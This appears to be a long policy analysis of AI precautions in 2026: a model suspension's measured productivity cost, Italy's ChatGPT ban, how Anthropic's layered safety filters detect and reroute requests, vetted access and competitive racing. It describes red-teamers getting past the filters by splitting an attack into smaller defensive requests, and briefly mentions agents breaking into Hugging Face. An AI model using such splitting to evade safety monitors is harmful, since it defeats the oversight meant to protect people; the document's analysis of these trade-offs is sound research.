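Comparing Fable 5 users before and after June 12 could mix the effect of losing the model with the effects of other changes at the same time, so Hua used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fable 5 users' merge rate fell from 94% to 91% when they lost the model, while the other developers' rate fell from 93% to 92% over the same days. The other developers had lost nothing, so their one-point fall must have another cause, such as a holiday. Subtracting it from the three-point fall leaves two points as the effect of losing Fable 5. The method assumes that both groups' rates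 would have moved in parallel without the suspension.

Hua applied the same idea to individual changes with this equation:

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if a change merged within a week and 0 if it did not. α stands for everything constant about the developer, such as skill, and γ for everything that affected all developers on that date. The three P terms apply only to the Fable 5 users and mark changes from before the release (P₀), from the three days when the model was first available (P₁) and from the two weeks after its return (P₃). The suspension has no term because it is the baseline, so β₁ and β₃ measure how much higher the merge rate was with Fable 5 than without it. The main estimate is the average of β₁ and β₃. ε is chance variation.

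Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with a slight loss, no effect or a gain of up to about four points. Developers with access didn't always use Fable 5, so Hua also estimated its effect on changes made with it, which was +2.7 points (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +8.0).

The Fable 5 users also didn't slow down. They opened an average of 4.8 changes a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it, counting all their work with or without AI. Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts, so they are weaker evidence than the merge rates.

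A second analysis looked at five upgrades in 2026, when developers chose to move to a newer Claude model. Among 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). The number of changes they merged per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who did not switch, with an interval of −4.9% to +10.2%. People who choose to switch may differ from those who don't, but these results fit those from the suspension. In both cases, a one-step change in model quality made little visible difference to everyday programming.

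### What the merge rate misses

Fable 5 users still had a very good model during the suspension. Of the changes they credited to Claude in that period, 74.6% named Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 12 days before Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. Hua suspects that most of the work developers hand to AI is easy enough for either model. The study measured the effect of falling back to the second-best model, and a developer left with no AI could have lost far more.

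The merge rate also had little room to rise. In the two weeks before the release, 92.7% of the Fable 5 users' changes merged within a week, so even a much better model might have raised the rate by only a few points. Hua also looked at merging within an hour, which had more room to rise, and again found no change, but the interval extended almost six points in each direction.

A merge is a weak sign of quality. In a sample of 2,019 changes, authors merged 95% of the changes themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge shows that a developer was satisfied with the code, but not how long it took to write. If Opus 4.8 needed three attempts where Fable 5 needed one, the change would still have merged, and the extra time would not appear in the data.

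Fable 5 had also been available for only three days when it was suspended on June 12, so users had little time to come to depend on it. A suspension after a year of use would presumably have hurt more. Fable 5 wrote 82.3% of users' Claude-credited changes in those three days, but only 26.9% in the two weeks after it returned. The drop may partly reflect indifference, but other factors could also explain it. Another third of the later changes named no model, mostly because of one developer's custom credit line. Anthropic also limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 until July 7 and charged extra afterward, and it had released another new model, Sonnet 5, on June 30.

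The interval understates how noisy the estimate is. Hua ran a placebo check comparing the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when nobody in either group had Fable 5. The difference should have been about zero. It was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but nearly twice the size of the effect Hua was trying to measure. The sample also covers little of these people's work, since only about 7% of their changes during the suspension carried a Claude credit. When Hua included all their changes and gave each developer equal weight, the gain from access was 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1), the only version of the main result that was statistically significant.

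The model was also used for more than programming. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete realistic freelance projects to a professional standard. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of them, about double the share for Opus 4.8. A client with a hundred such projects would have had about eight fewer finished after falling back to the older model. The two models can therefore differ greatly on hard work even if they are nearly interchangeable on routine work.

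Security workers may have lost more than programmers. The signers of an open letter, described in The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, argued that attackers could turn to other models or older techniques, while defenders who followed the rules lost their best tools. Nobody has measured this loss. The letter's argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, because if Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do the same security work as Fable 5, defenders could have used them and lost little. Both arguments can be right only if the model was better at work that the Amazon findings didn't cover. That is plausible for Mythos 5, whose users faced far fewer safeguards, but less so for Fable 5, which refused many security requests even before the shutdown.

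### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's earlier ban on ChatGPT offers a comparison. On March 31, 2023, the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, after a flaw had exposed some users' chats and personal information. OpenAI cut off users in Italy the same day. It restored the service on April 28, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The ban wasn't a response to ChatGPT's capabilities, so it wasn't the kind of precaution that Fable 5's critics feared. But it was sudden, national and temporary, and researchers could again compare people who had lost a tool with people who had not.

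Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, applied difference-in-differences to more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days from March 27 to 30 with the four from April 3 to 6, stopping there because of Easter. Their main outcome was whether a user produced anything on a given day, which happened on about 23% of days. The estimated effect of Italy's ban was +0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. This is not a detectable effect, and it makes a fall of more than about one point unlikely.

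The ban did reduce one kind of work, which was closing issues (reports of bugs or tasks that need doing). The chance that a user in Italy closed an issue on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.42%, a drop of about a third.

Less experienced users became more productive without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky counted users as less experienced if their accounts dated from 2017 or later, a crude measure. In the first two working days of the ban, these users were about 10% more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their code. The gain then shrank. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 gave beginners code with errors they couldn't recognize, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. The result is probably a poor guide to what beginners would lose today, but it shows that people can keep using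 a tool that slows them down.

Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, ranked industries by how many of their tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. A portfolio that bet on the most exposed Italian firms and against the least exposed lost 1.5% in the three days after the announcement and 5.5% over the whole ban. Compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe, the more exposed Italian firms lost about 9% of their value, and small and new companies lost the most.

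Lost work during the ban can't explain a fall of 9%. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it earned nothing for a month, and losing ChatGPT did not stop any Italian company from earning. If investors were reacting to the ban at all, they must have been reacting to something longer lasting. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and they suggest that the ban had shaken confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. The Italian market as a whole did not fall significantly, so some of the exposed firms' loss may have been their competitors' gain, which would make 9% a poor estimate of what the country lost.

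*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the research, found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts did, and that their forecasts became less accurate. This is better evidence of lost work than the share prices, because both groups covered the same companies and only the analysts in Italy had lost ChatGPT.

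### Losing the best model and losing AI altogether

Losing the best model should cost much less than losing AI altogether, because people can fall back on the second-best. The Italian ban might seem to be the test of this, since it took away the leading chatbot when few people had another. But programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Searches for software that disguises a user's location also jumped within days, so some people presumably went on using ChatGPT. (Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard as another alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Google did not launch it in Europe until July.)

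Both bans removed one AI product and left others available, and programmers' overall output barely changed in either case. Neither ban showed what would happen if every AI system disappeared. The claim that this would be far worse is mainly an inference, but a fairly safe one for 2026, when programmers gave AI much more of their work than in 2023.

The reasoning leads to a rule for short suspensions. What a user loses each day is the gap between the value of the restricted tool and the value of the next best one that the user can still get. The total loss is roughly:

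loss = number of users × daily gap per user × number of days

Applied to Fable 5, the rule needs several assumptions:

- One million developers would have used the model every working day.
- Each spends two hours a day on tasks done with AI, and an hour of their time is worth $60.
- Losing Fable 5 set them back by a full year of AI progress. This is generous, given that Opus 4.8 was 12 days older.
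- A year of progress shortens such tasks by about 8%. Hua cites an experiment with this result for consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and programming may differ.

Under these assumptions, each developer lost about 10 minutes a day, worth $10. The suspension covered 12 weekdays, from June 15 to June 30, so the loss was $120 per developer and $120 million in total. If the order had cut off all AI and added an hour a day to each developer's tasks, the loss would have been $720 million.

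The gap is the least certain of the three numbers and matters most. Hua's results are compatible with a gap of zero, in which case the loss is zero however many people used the model. But even a tiny gap can add up to a large loss across many users. If 200 million casual users would each have paid one cent a day to keep Fable 5, they lost $38 million in total over the 19 days.

Doubling the length of a suspension would not always double the losses. The first days may be the worst, because people have to interrupt their work and set up another tool. Later, other models can improve and close the gap with the suspended one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 24, and it scored 79.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, less than a point below Fable 5. If the suspension had lasted until then, programmers would have had a nearly equal substitute after six weeks, assuming the government did not restrict Opus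 5 as well.

Some costs don't depend on how long the suspension lasts. The Italian share prices suggest that investors can lose confidence after a four-week ban and not regain it when the ban ends. Companies that lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday evening might hesitate to build on the next model, and foreign customers had a reason to look for suppliers outside the United States. Hua's data could not show any of these costs.

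The filter that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back could also waste more of developers' time than the suspension did. Anthropic says it blocks more harmless requests during routine coding than the old filter did. If it wastes 30 seconds of each developer's working day, each will lose the same two hours they lost to the suspension in 240 working days, or about a year.

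## How much harmless work do precautionary filters block?

Automated filters are the mildest common restriction on AI models. Fable 5 launched with several, and Anthropic tightened one to end the 19-day suspension. A filter's mistake usually inconveniences a user only slightly, but the filters check every request, so the mistakes add up.

Anthropic's filters are smaller AI systems that monitor the main model's conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, describes a security filter with two stages. A simple detector reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block. After a block, an older Claude model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a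 fallback.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that after a block in the company's apps, the rest of the conversation stays on the weaker model unless the user switches back. The filter also checks files and search results the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger it. Developers who build their own products on Fable have to set up the fallback to the weaker model themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer.

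### The safety margin

Fable 5's filters deliberately block clearly harmful requests, such as those for a chain of working attacks on a computer system, and dual-use requests, which a criminal and a security team could both have reason to make. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic wrote that this margin was much larger than in any of its earlier launches.

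Filters block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin because they can misclassify dangerous ones. A dangerous request that looks somewhat safer than it is falls inside this margin, so the filter still blocks it. The margin also limits the damage when someone tricks the filter, because a minor trick usually unlocks only the probably harmless requests. Anthropic puts the Amazon researchers' findings in this category.

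A wider margin does not stop every attack. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1's filters, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known attacks with the model's help. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten of the possible breaches it reported, the testers had split the task into smaller defensive or educational requests, which Anthropic's rules allow. A filter that blocked those requests would also block the same questions from students and defenders.

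Anthropic's count of false positives leaves out many of the harmless requests its filter blocks. If a vaccine researcher asks about a virus and the filter sends the question to a weaker model, Anthropic does not count this as a mistake, because it means to block virology. But the question was harmless, so it was wrongly blocked.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate filter will mostly block harmless requests if misuse is rare. In an invented example, people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. The filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest. It therefore stops about 10 dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are dangerous is:

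(10 × 0.99) / (10 × 0.99 + 999,990 × 0.001) ≈ 1%

Raising the 99% detection rate would hardly change this, since the filter already catches nearly all dangerous requests. The error rate on harmless requests matters far more. If it fell to 0.01%, the filter would still block about 100 harmless requests for every 10 dangerous ones.

The safety margin makes the ratio worse. Suppose the same filter without a margin would catch 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly block 0.02% of the others, or 9 dangerous requests and 200 harmless ones. Adding the margin catches about one more dangerous request and blocks 800 more harmless ones.

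Wrongly blocking 800 requests could still be worthwhile if it stops a serious attack. If each blocked request wastes a minute, the total loss is about 13 hours. That loss is much harder to justify if the attacker would have failed anyway or could have used another model.

The average also doesn't show who is affected. If 10,000 of the million requests concern biology or security, and all of the filter's mistakes fall on those, people working on these subjects have 10% of their requests blocked.

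### How much traffic the filters affect

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is the best overall figure, but it does not measure the share of harmless requests that the filters block. It counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and it includes blocks that stopped real misuse. The data also come from before Anthropic tightened the security filter in July and later loosened both main filters.

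Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* includes a September comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which, like the versions before them, differ only in their safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming and related work, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. When the filters intervened, a weaker model took over and presumably completed some of those tasks. If the filters caused the whole gap, they must therefore have affected at least 5% of the tasks, all of them harmless. Some of the gap could be chance, and the test may include more security work than ordinary programming does.

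### The biology filter

Anthropic's earlier filters blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but its filters for Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. The company thought well-resourced attackers might now get real help with risky research, though the same abilities can also serve medicine. For example, Mythos 5 was good at predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy, but someone could also use that skill to design a dangerous virus.

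Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter on August 7. The company had rewritten the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked experts to comment on the new rules, and retrained the filter. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help to understand symptoms, interpret lab results and study biology.

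The improvement was much smaller for professional biologists. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When it announced Fable 5.1, Anthropic described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which would not cover research.

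Anthropic defends the broad filter by saying that a precise one was not ready, and that waiting for it would have delayed the whole model "by weeks or months". The new filter arrived 59 days after the launch, which fits that estimate. The broad filter was clearly better than a delay. Programmers got Fable 5 in June, and biologists lost little, because a delay would also have left them with the older models.

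The defense is weaker if the alternative was to build the narrower filter sooner. Much of the August improvement came from writing down which uses were harmless, and questions about lab results are obviously harmless. Anthropic says such filters need repeated testing, especially to withstand people who try to trick them. Outsiders can't tell how much sooner Anthropic could have finished with more staff.

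### The security filter

Security researchers began complaining as soon as Fable 5 came out. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security group X-Force said that the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including "reading a blog post". Another researcher in the article had triggered the filter by asking for a code review. Matt Suiche, of an AI security startup, complained that the filter treated a request to write secure code as security work, when it is simply good programming. According to AIChief, Suiche guessed that the filter mostly looked for keywords, but he considered the strictness understandable so early on.

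Anthropic describes its filters as trained AI systems, so the guess about keywords is probably wrong. The complaints are still good evidence of what kinds of harmless work the filter blocked, but they don't reliably show how often this happened, because people rarely post online about requests that went through.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, it reported that the model's new security filter produced 60% fewer false positives than the previous filter on Fable 5. It also told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let everyone use the model to find flaws in source code. The previous filter was probably the stricter one from July. If so, some of the gain only reversed that tightening, although Anthropic says the new filter also makes fewer mistakes than the one Fable 5 launched with.

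The filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled software, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a sensible way to separate the two groups, but it means the filter also blocks defenders who want to check software they bought. The filter also blocks penetration testing, in which companies pay people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses.

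In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5, a less capable model. The company had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at cyberattacks. Better filters may therefore not reduce the amount of harmless work blocked for long, if each new model is dangerous enough to need a wider margin. In its guidance, which now also covers Fable 5.2, the company still tells people doing routine security work to expect frequent fallbacks.

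### Who bears the cost

Most users lose little. Someone whose question about a blood test goes to Opus still gets an answer from a very good model, and such questions have rarely triggered the filter since August. As with the June suspension, the loss is the gap in ability between the restricted model and the next best one, so it is largest where Fable is furthest ahead.

That gap could be large for drug developers. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 targets in the body, often a first step toward a drug, and sent the designs to two outside organizations for testing. Nearly half of them worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. To get ten working proteins, a laboratory would need to test about 20 designs at Mythos 5.1's rate and between 67 and 100 at the typical rate. These figures come from a company advertising its product. Biologists whom the filter blocks also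 get Opus 5 instead, which may close part of the gap.

How much defenders lose depends on their work. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of attempts and Opus 5 in 79.4%, so a defender who only needs to find flaws loses almost nothing by using Opus 5. In another test, which required a working attack on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Penetration testers need to build working attacks to show that a weakness is real. Criminals want that ability most, so the filter hinders defenders most where it is most justified. The gap is probably wider for people without special access, because security requests to Fable fall back to the older Opus 4.8.

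Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's filters also limited AI researchers' work on building advanced AI, and that users could not see this limit at first.

False alarms also cost some users money. Anthropic charges for a biology request even if the filter blocks it before the model produces anything, and charges separately for the weaker model's answer. It says that charging disrupts organized attacks on the filters, and that biology is among the subjects where the filters make the fewest mistakes. It does not charge for security requests blocked before the model starts to answer.

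Anthropic loses business too. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Losing business gives Anthropic a motive to fix mistakes that annoy many customers. It has less motive to fix those that affect a rare disease laboratory with a small account, even if the laboratory's work would benefit many people who have never paid Anthropic.

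### Vetted access

The obvious remedy is vetted access, which means lifting the filter for users who have been checked and approved. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may write the same request, so a filter that checks only the request can't tell them apart. If approved users had sent 900 of the 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in the invented example, lifting the filter for them would leave only 100 wrongly blocked. But the filter would no longer stop an approved user who turned out to be malicious, or someone who stole an approved account.

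The programs have opened slowly. At Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. By September 1 it had enrolled its first participants in a biology program developed with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organizations to apply through expanded programs for biology and security. Many legitimate researchers therefore waited months for abilities that Anthropic already had.

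Admission also depends on belonging to a suitable organization. For its biology program, OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI describes a second program in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, where it acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. That program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. An independent scientist, a student with an unusual project, or a startup that is still being founded would have trouble meeting these conditions. Anthropic's rules mention vetted individuals as well as organizations, which might help some of them.

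These conditions protect imperfectly against the most capable attackers. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably run biological or chemical weapons programs. Such a state could set up a real institute with a respectable mission, which an honest amateur can't do.

Companies can also share the results of a dangerous ability without sharing the ability. Claude Security, an Anthropic product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it without direct access to Mythos. Volunteers who maintain free software seldom have enterprise accounts, though they may benefit from the $35 million fund for open-source security described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Biology has no close equivalent yet,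 because a drug developer usually needs to explore many designs and can't hand over a finished product for checking.

### Research that never happened

Anthropic's announcements give the percentage by which blocks fell, but not how many harmless requests the filters still stop or how many attacks they prevent. The company could estimate both by having experts review a random sample of blocked requests. But the reviewers would often be unable to tell what a dual-use request was for.

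The larger gap in the data is the work people never submit. A biologist who reads that Fable is not recommended for professional research may never try it, so the filter's log will not include the experiment the model could have helped with. If frustrated users leave, the number of blocked requests falls, and the filter appears to have improved. Nobody has measured how much research people abandoned, delayed or did with a weaker model because of these filters.

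If a vetted-access program has more qualified applicants than places, the company could choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the work of those who got access with the work of those who didn't. The difference would show how much access helped people who wanted it enough to apply, but not how much the filters hindered people who had no institution to apply through.

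## Does restraint hand the lead to competitors?

Customers who lose access to a model can buy from someone else, and rivals can catch up while the developer waits. A developer can therefore lose its lead because of a false alarm. Whether it does depends on how far ahead it was, how long the restriction lasts and who else holds back.

### Lead and delay

Suppose a developer is L months ahead of a rival, so the rival will need L months to match what the developer has today. A restriction then stops the developer's progress for d months. If the rival keeps working at its usual pace, the new lead is:

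new lead = L − d

A false alarm that delays a developer by fewer months than its lead over a rival only shortens that lead, but a delay longer than the lead lets the rival overtake. A justified restriction would cause the same delay, but it would also prevent some harm.

The result changes if other companies have to stop too. Suppose the developer is three months ahead of its closest domestic rival and eight months ahead of its closest foreign one, and the restriction lasts five months.

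| Who stops for five months | Developer's position against the domestic rival | Developer's position against the foreign rival |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 2 months behind | 3 months ahead |
| Every company in the country | 3 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| Every company everywhere | 3 months ahead | 8 months ahead |

The developer does worst when it stops alone, but its country still leads the foreign company by five months because the domestic rival takes over the lead. If the government stops both domestic companies, the country's lead falls to three months.

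Developers rarely know how far ahead of their rivals they are. Rivals keep quiet about unreleased models, and even public ones are hard to compare. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend. If a developer's estimated lead over a rival had the same range, a four-month delay could leave it anywhere from one month behind to nine months ahead.

A restriction can also reduce the leader's advantage by less than its length suggests. A company that delays a release but continues its research keeps its technical lead, although customers have to wait. A halt in research may also slow rivals that rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) judges that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek almost certainly closed much of the gap with American models this way. If a quarter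 of a rival's progress came from copying the leader's newest models, a five-month halt would shorten the leader's lead by less than four months.

Delays from false alarms add up. Four unnecessary two-month halts would use up an eight-month lead, unless the developer is faster than its rival and regains some of that lead between halts.

### One company holding back alone

The argument that restraint does harm is strongest when a company acts alone. It loses sales during the delay, and the rival that overtakes it may be less careful. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that responsible developers who stopped while others went on would lose their ability to do safety research. A false alarm that led a responsible developer to stop could therefore leave the world less safe.

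Anthropic accepted the risk of falling behind competitors in principle until February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if "competitors are blazing ahead".

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it wrote that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, first applied to Claude Opus 4, on its own and "at reasonable costs". It doubted that this would stay true for more dangerous models. It cited a report by the research organization RAND on a security standard meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. RAND considers that standard currently impossible to meet and likely to require help from national security agencies.

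Anthropic had also hoped that its warnings would persuade others to act, but it found that uncertain warnings did not. When it applied safeguards as a precaution, as with Opus 4, it could not argue strongly that other companies should do the same, because it was unsure the safeguards were needed. This makes false alarms more damaging, because a company will more often be the only one restricting its AI when the evidence for doing so is weak.

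In the July version of the policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that comes with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risk under control, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

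Anthropic promises to wait only for as long as its lead over competitors lasts. The promise doesn't cover a close race against careless rivals, where waiting would do the most harm. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

So far, Anthropic does not seem to have lost its position through restraint. Karpf wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that the company was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This was five months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and less than three months after the 19-day suspension ended. Anthropic might have grown even faster without these restrictions, and a company with a smaller lead might not have coped as well.

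Rivals sometimes copy a restriction, which reduces the disadvantage to the company that restricted first. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first. Google later limited Gemini 4 Argon much as Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Google might have done the same without Anthropic's example.

### How allies and customers reacted to the June suspension

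The US order of June 2026 applied to a single company, but it is the best evidence so far of how allies react when a government cuts off a leading model. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, wrote that the "kill switch", the power to turn off a digital service from abroad, had become real. It listed smaller precedents: Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

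The council called for European governments to favor European suppliers, for measures to make changing suppliers easier, and for enough computing power to build European models. It warned that American services hosted in French data centers could still be switched off. It also saw a chance for European, Canadian and Asian companies to hire foreign developers at American technology companies who now face US restrictions.

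Other commentators thought the reversals had damaged trust as much as the order itself had. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, considered the order irrelevant to the real security problem. It called doubts about American reliability as a partner and a source of technology "justified".

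None of this shows that customers left. The French council's note contains proposals, and the two think tanks give opinions about reputation. The council also concedes in a footnote that the most advanced models don't necessarily bring significant productivity gains yet, so losing them would be a less urgent problem than the note suggests.

Hua's study of programmers on GitHub comes closest to measuring switching, and it suggests there was little. When the programmers lost Fable 5, most of the work they credited to Claude named Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. But this breakdown covered only Claude models, so it could not show who had moved to OpenAI or to a Chinese developer. Joseph Perla's remark about users relying less on Claude concerned the filters, and his business benefits when customers switch between models.

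Customers who wanted to leave had few good alternatives. Switching to another American company would not protect them from an order by the same government. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the order cut off companies and public bodies in allied countries without notice, and that their contracts gave them no redress. But they also report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for leading models, and that the cost of competing at the top grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. At that rate, a country that could just afford to compete today would need 8 to 43 times as much money in three years.

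They conclude that most countries can't train leading models as fast as the leaders do. They instead recommend negotiated guarantees of access, control over the computers that run the models, shared regional projects, and open-weight models as a backup. Any such shift would happen through budgets and contracts over several years, so the lack of measured switching within a few months is only weak evidence that the order did no lasting commercial damage.

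Open-weight models are the fastest substitute because no government can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded. On July 16, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said the weights would follow by July 27. A joint British and American assessment, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a simulated corporate network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven.

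A harder test required working attacks on 41 recent flaws in a web browser component. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. A customer who lost a leading American model could not have fully replaced it with the best open one for this kind of work.

The comparison overstates how useful the American models are with their safeguards on, because the testers had switched those safeguards off. A penetration tester whose requests Fable 5 blocks might get further with Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model. Criminals could also switch to Kimi K3, whose own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If a precaution pushes users toward open-weight models, the careful developer could lose business while some of the danger remains.

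### Does the racing argument hold?

Many politicians and companies conclude from such worries that safety rules help foreign rivals. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the country would lose the race to China without it. The ban never became law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) calls the idea behind such warnings the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three false assumptions: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down a great deal, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer overall.

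Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up within months, a country that gives up safety rules to move faster gains only a brief advantage.

The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. In April, Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on a corporate network. By late July, an open-weight model had completed such an attack, but only once in ten attempts. Rivals can reach a particular ability within months of the leader, but the closed models had also improved by then and were still far ahead. A country can keep a lead for years even if rivals reach each milestone soon after it does.

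The assumption also becomes more plausible if AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code in its products and research systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. If the leader's better models let it do research faster than its rivals, its lead will keep growing, and a five-month halt could shrink that lead by much more than five months. But distillation and leaks could let rivals catch up, and nobody has shown which effect will be stronger.

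Abiri doubts that rules slow developers much, and the record fits that view fairly well. Anthropic called the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards reasonable. Google delayed Argon's wide release by thirteen days, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra by several weeks. The US government's voluntary program asks developers for up to 30 days of early access before they release certain models to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy. A developer with a six-month lead would still be about five months ahead after a full 30-day delay.

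Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty for developers and investors, but the evidence for this is thinner. Much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental rules, and one review of it found generally small effects on competitiveness, though even a small loss is a disadvantage. Current rules are also mild compared with a long development pause, and Anthropic expects the safeguards that future models may need to cost much more.

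Leading in AI does bring a gain in security. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. If a hostile state had built that model first, it could have used the same flaws for attacks. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also argues that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens and change the balance of power between nations.

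Defenders gained from Mythos Preview because Anthropic had a lead and used it with restraint. It let selected partners repair software in the months before others caught up, whereas an immediate public release would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders. Speed can also create dangers at home. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company, and Woodward and Rogoyski blame people there for reducing the safeguards and failing to isolate the test. Abiri is right that racing without rules doesn't automatically make a country safer, but losing the lead could still be harmful.

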